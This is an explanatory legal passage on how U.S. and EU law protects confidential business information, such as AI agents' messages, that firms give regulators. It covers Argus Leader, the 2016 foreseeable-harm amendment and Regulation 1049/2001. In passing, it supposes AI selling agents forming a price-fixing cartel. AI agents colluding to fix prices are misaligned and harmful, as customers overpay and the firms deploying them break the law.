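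The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the likely harm to the shops wasn't substantial. The department didn't appeal, but a grocers' trade association did. By 6 votes to 3, the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

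The ruling makes it safer for American firms to give regulators their agents' messages. A manufacturer now has to show that it kept an old price ceiling private, rather than forecast how much a competitor would gain from learning it. End-to-end encryption is good evidence that it did. The manufacturer should also get the regulator's assurance of confidentiality in writing before handing over the messages.

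Three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm because they worried that agencies and companies could otherwise hide too much from the public. If a regulator investigates a cartel of selling agents and closes the case without action, for example, customers who overpaid may never see the agents' messages. A 2016 amendment may help them because it lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about how this requirement applies to commercial information.

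Federal law generally exempts material that the FTC obtains through compulsory demands from public-records requests. The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic such demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the government may also have to pay compensation if it discloses secrets that it had explicitly promised by law to protect.

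In the EU, anyone can request the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a firm's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies it supervises under the 2026 amendments, including the companies' names and the main content of the decisions, while taking confidentiality into account. A decision about price-fixing agents would probably have to describe some of their messages, and a competitor might recognise a supplier's terms even with the figures removed.

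A regulator can reduce these risks by collecting less data. It could inspect a log on the firm's premises and copy only the messages it needs as evidence, or accept a cryptographic proof for a simple question, such as whether a price exceeded a ceiling. It would then have less data to compare across firms, so this approach suits an inquiry into one supplier better than a search for patterns across a whole market.
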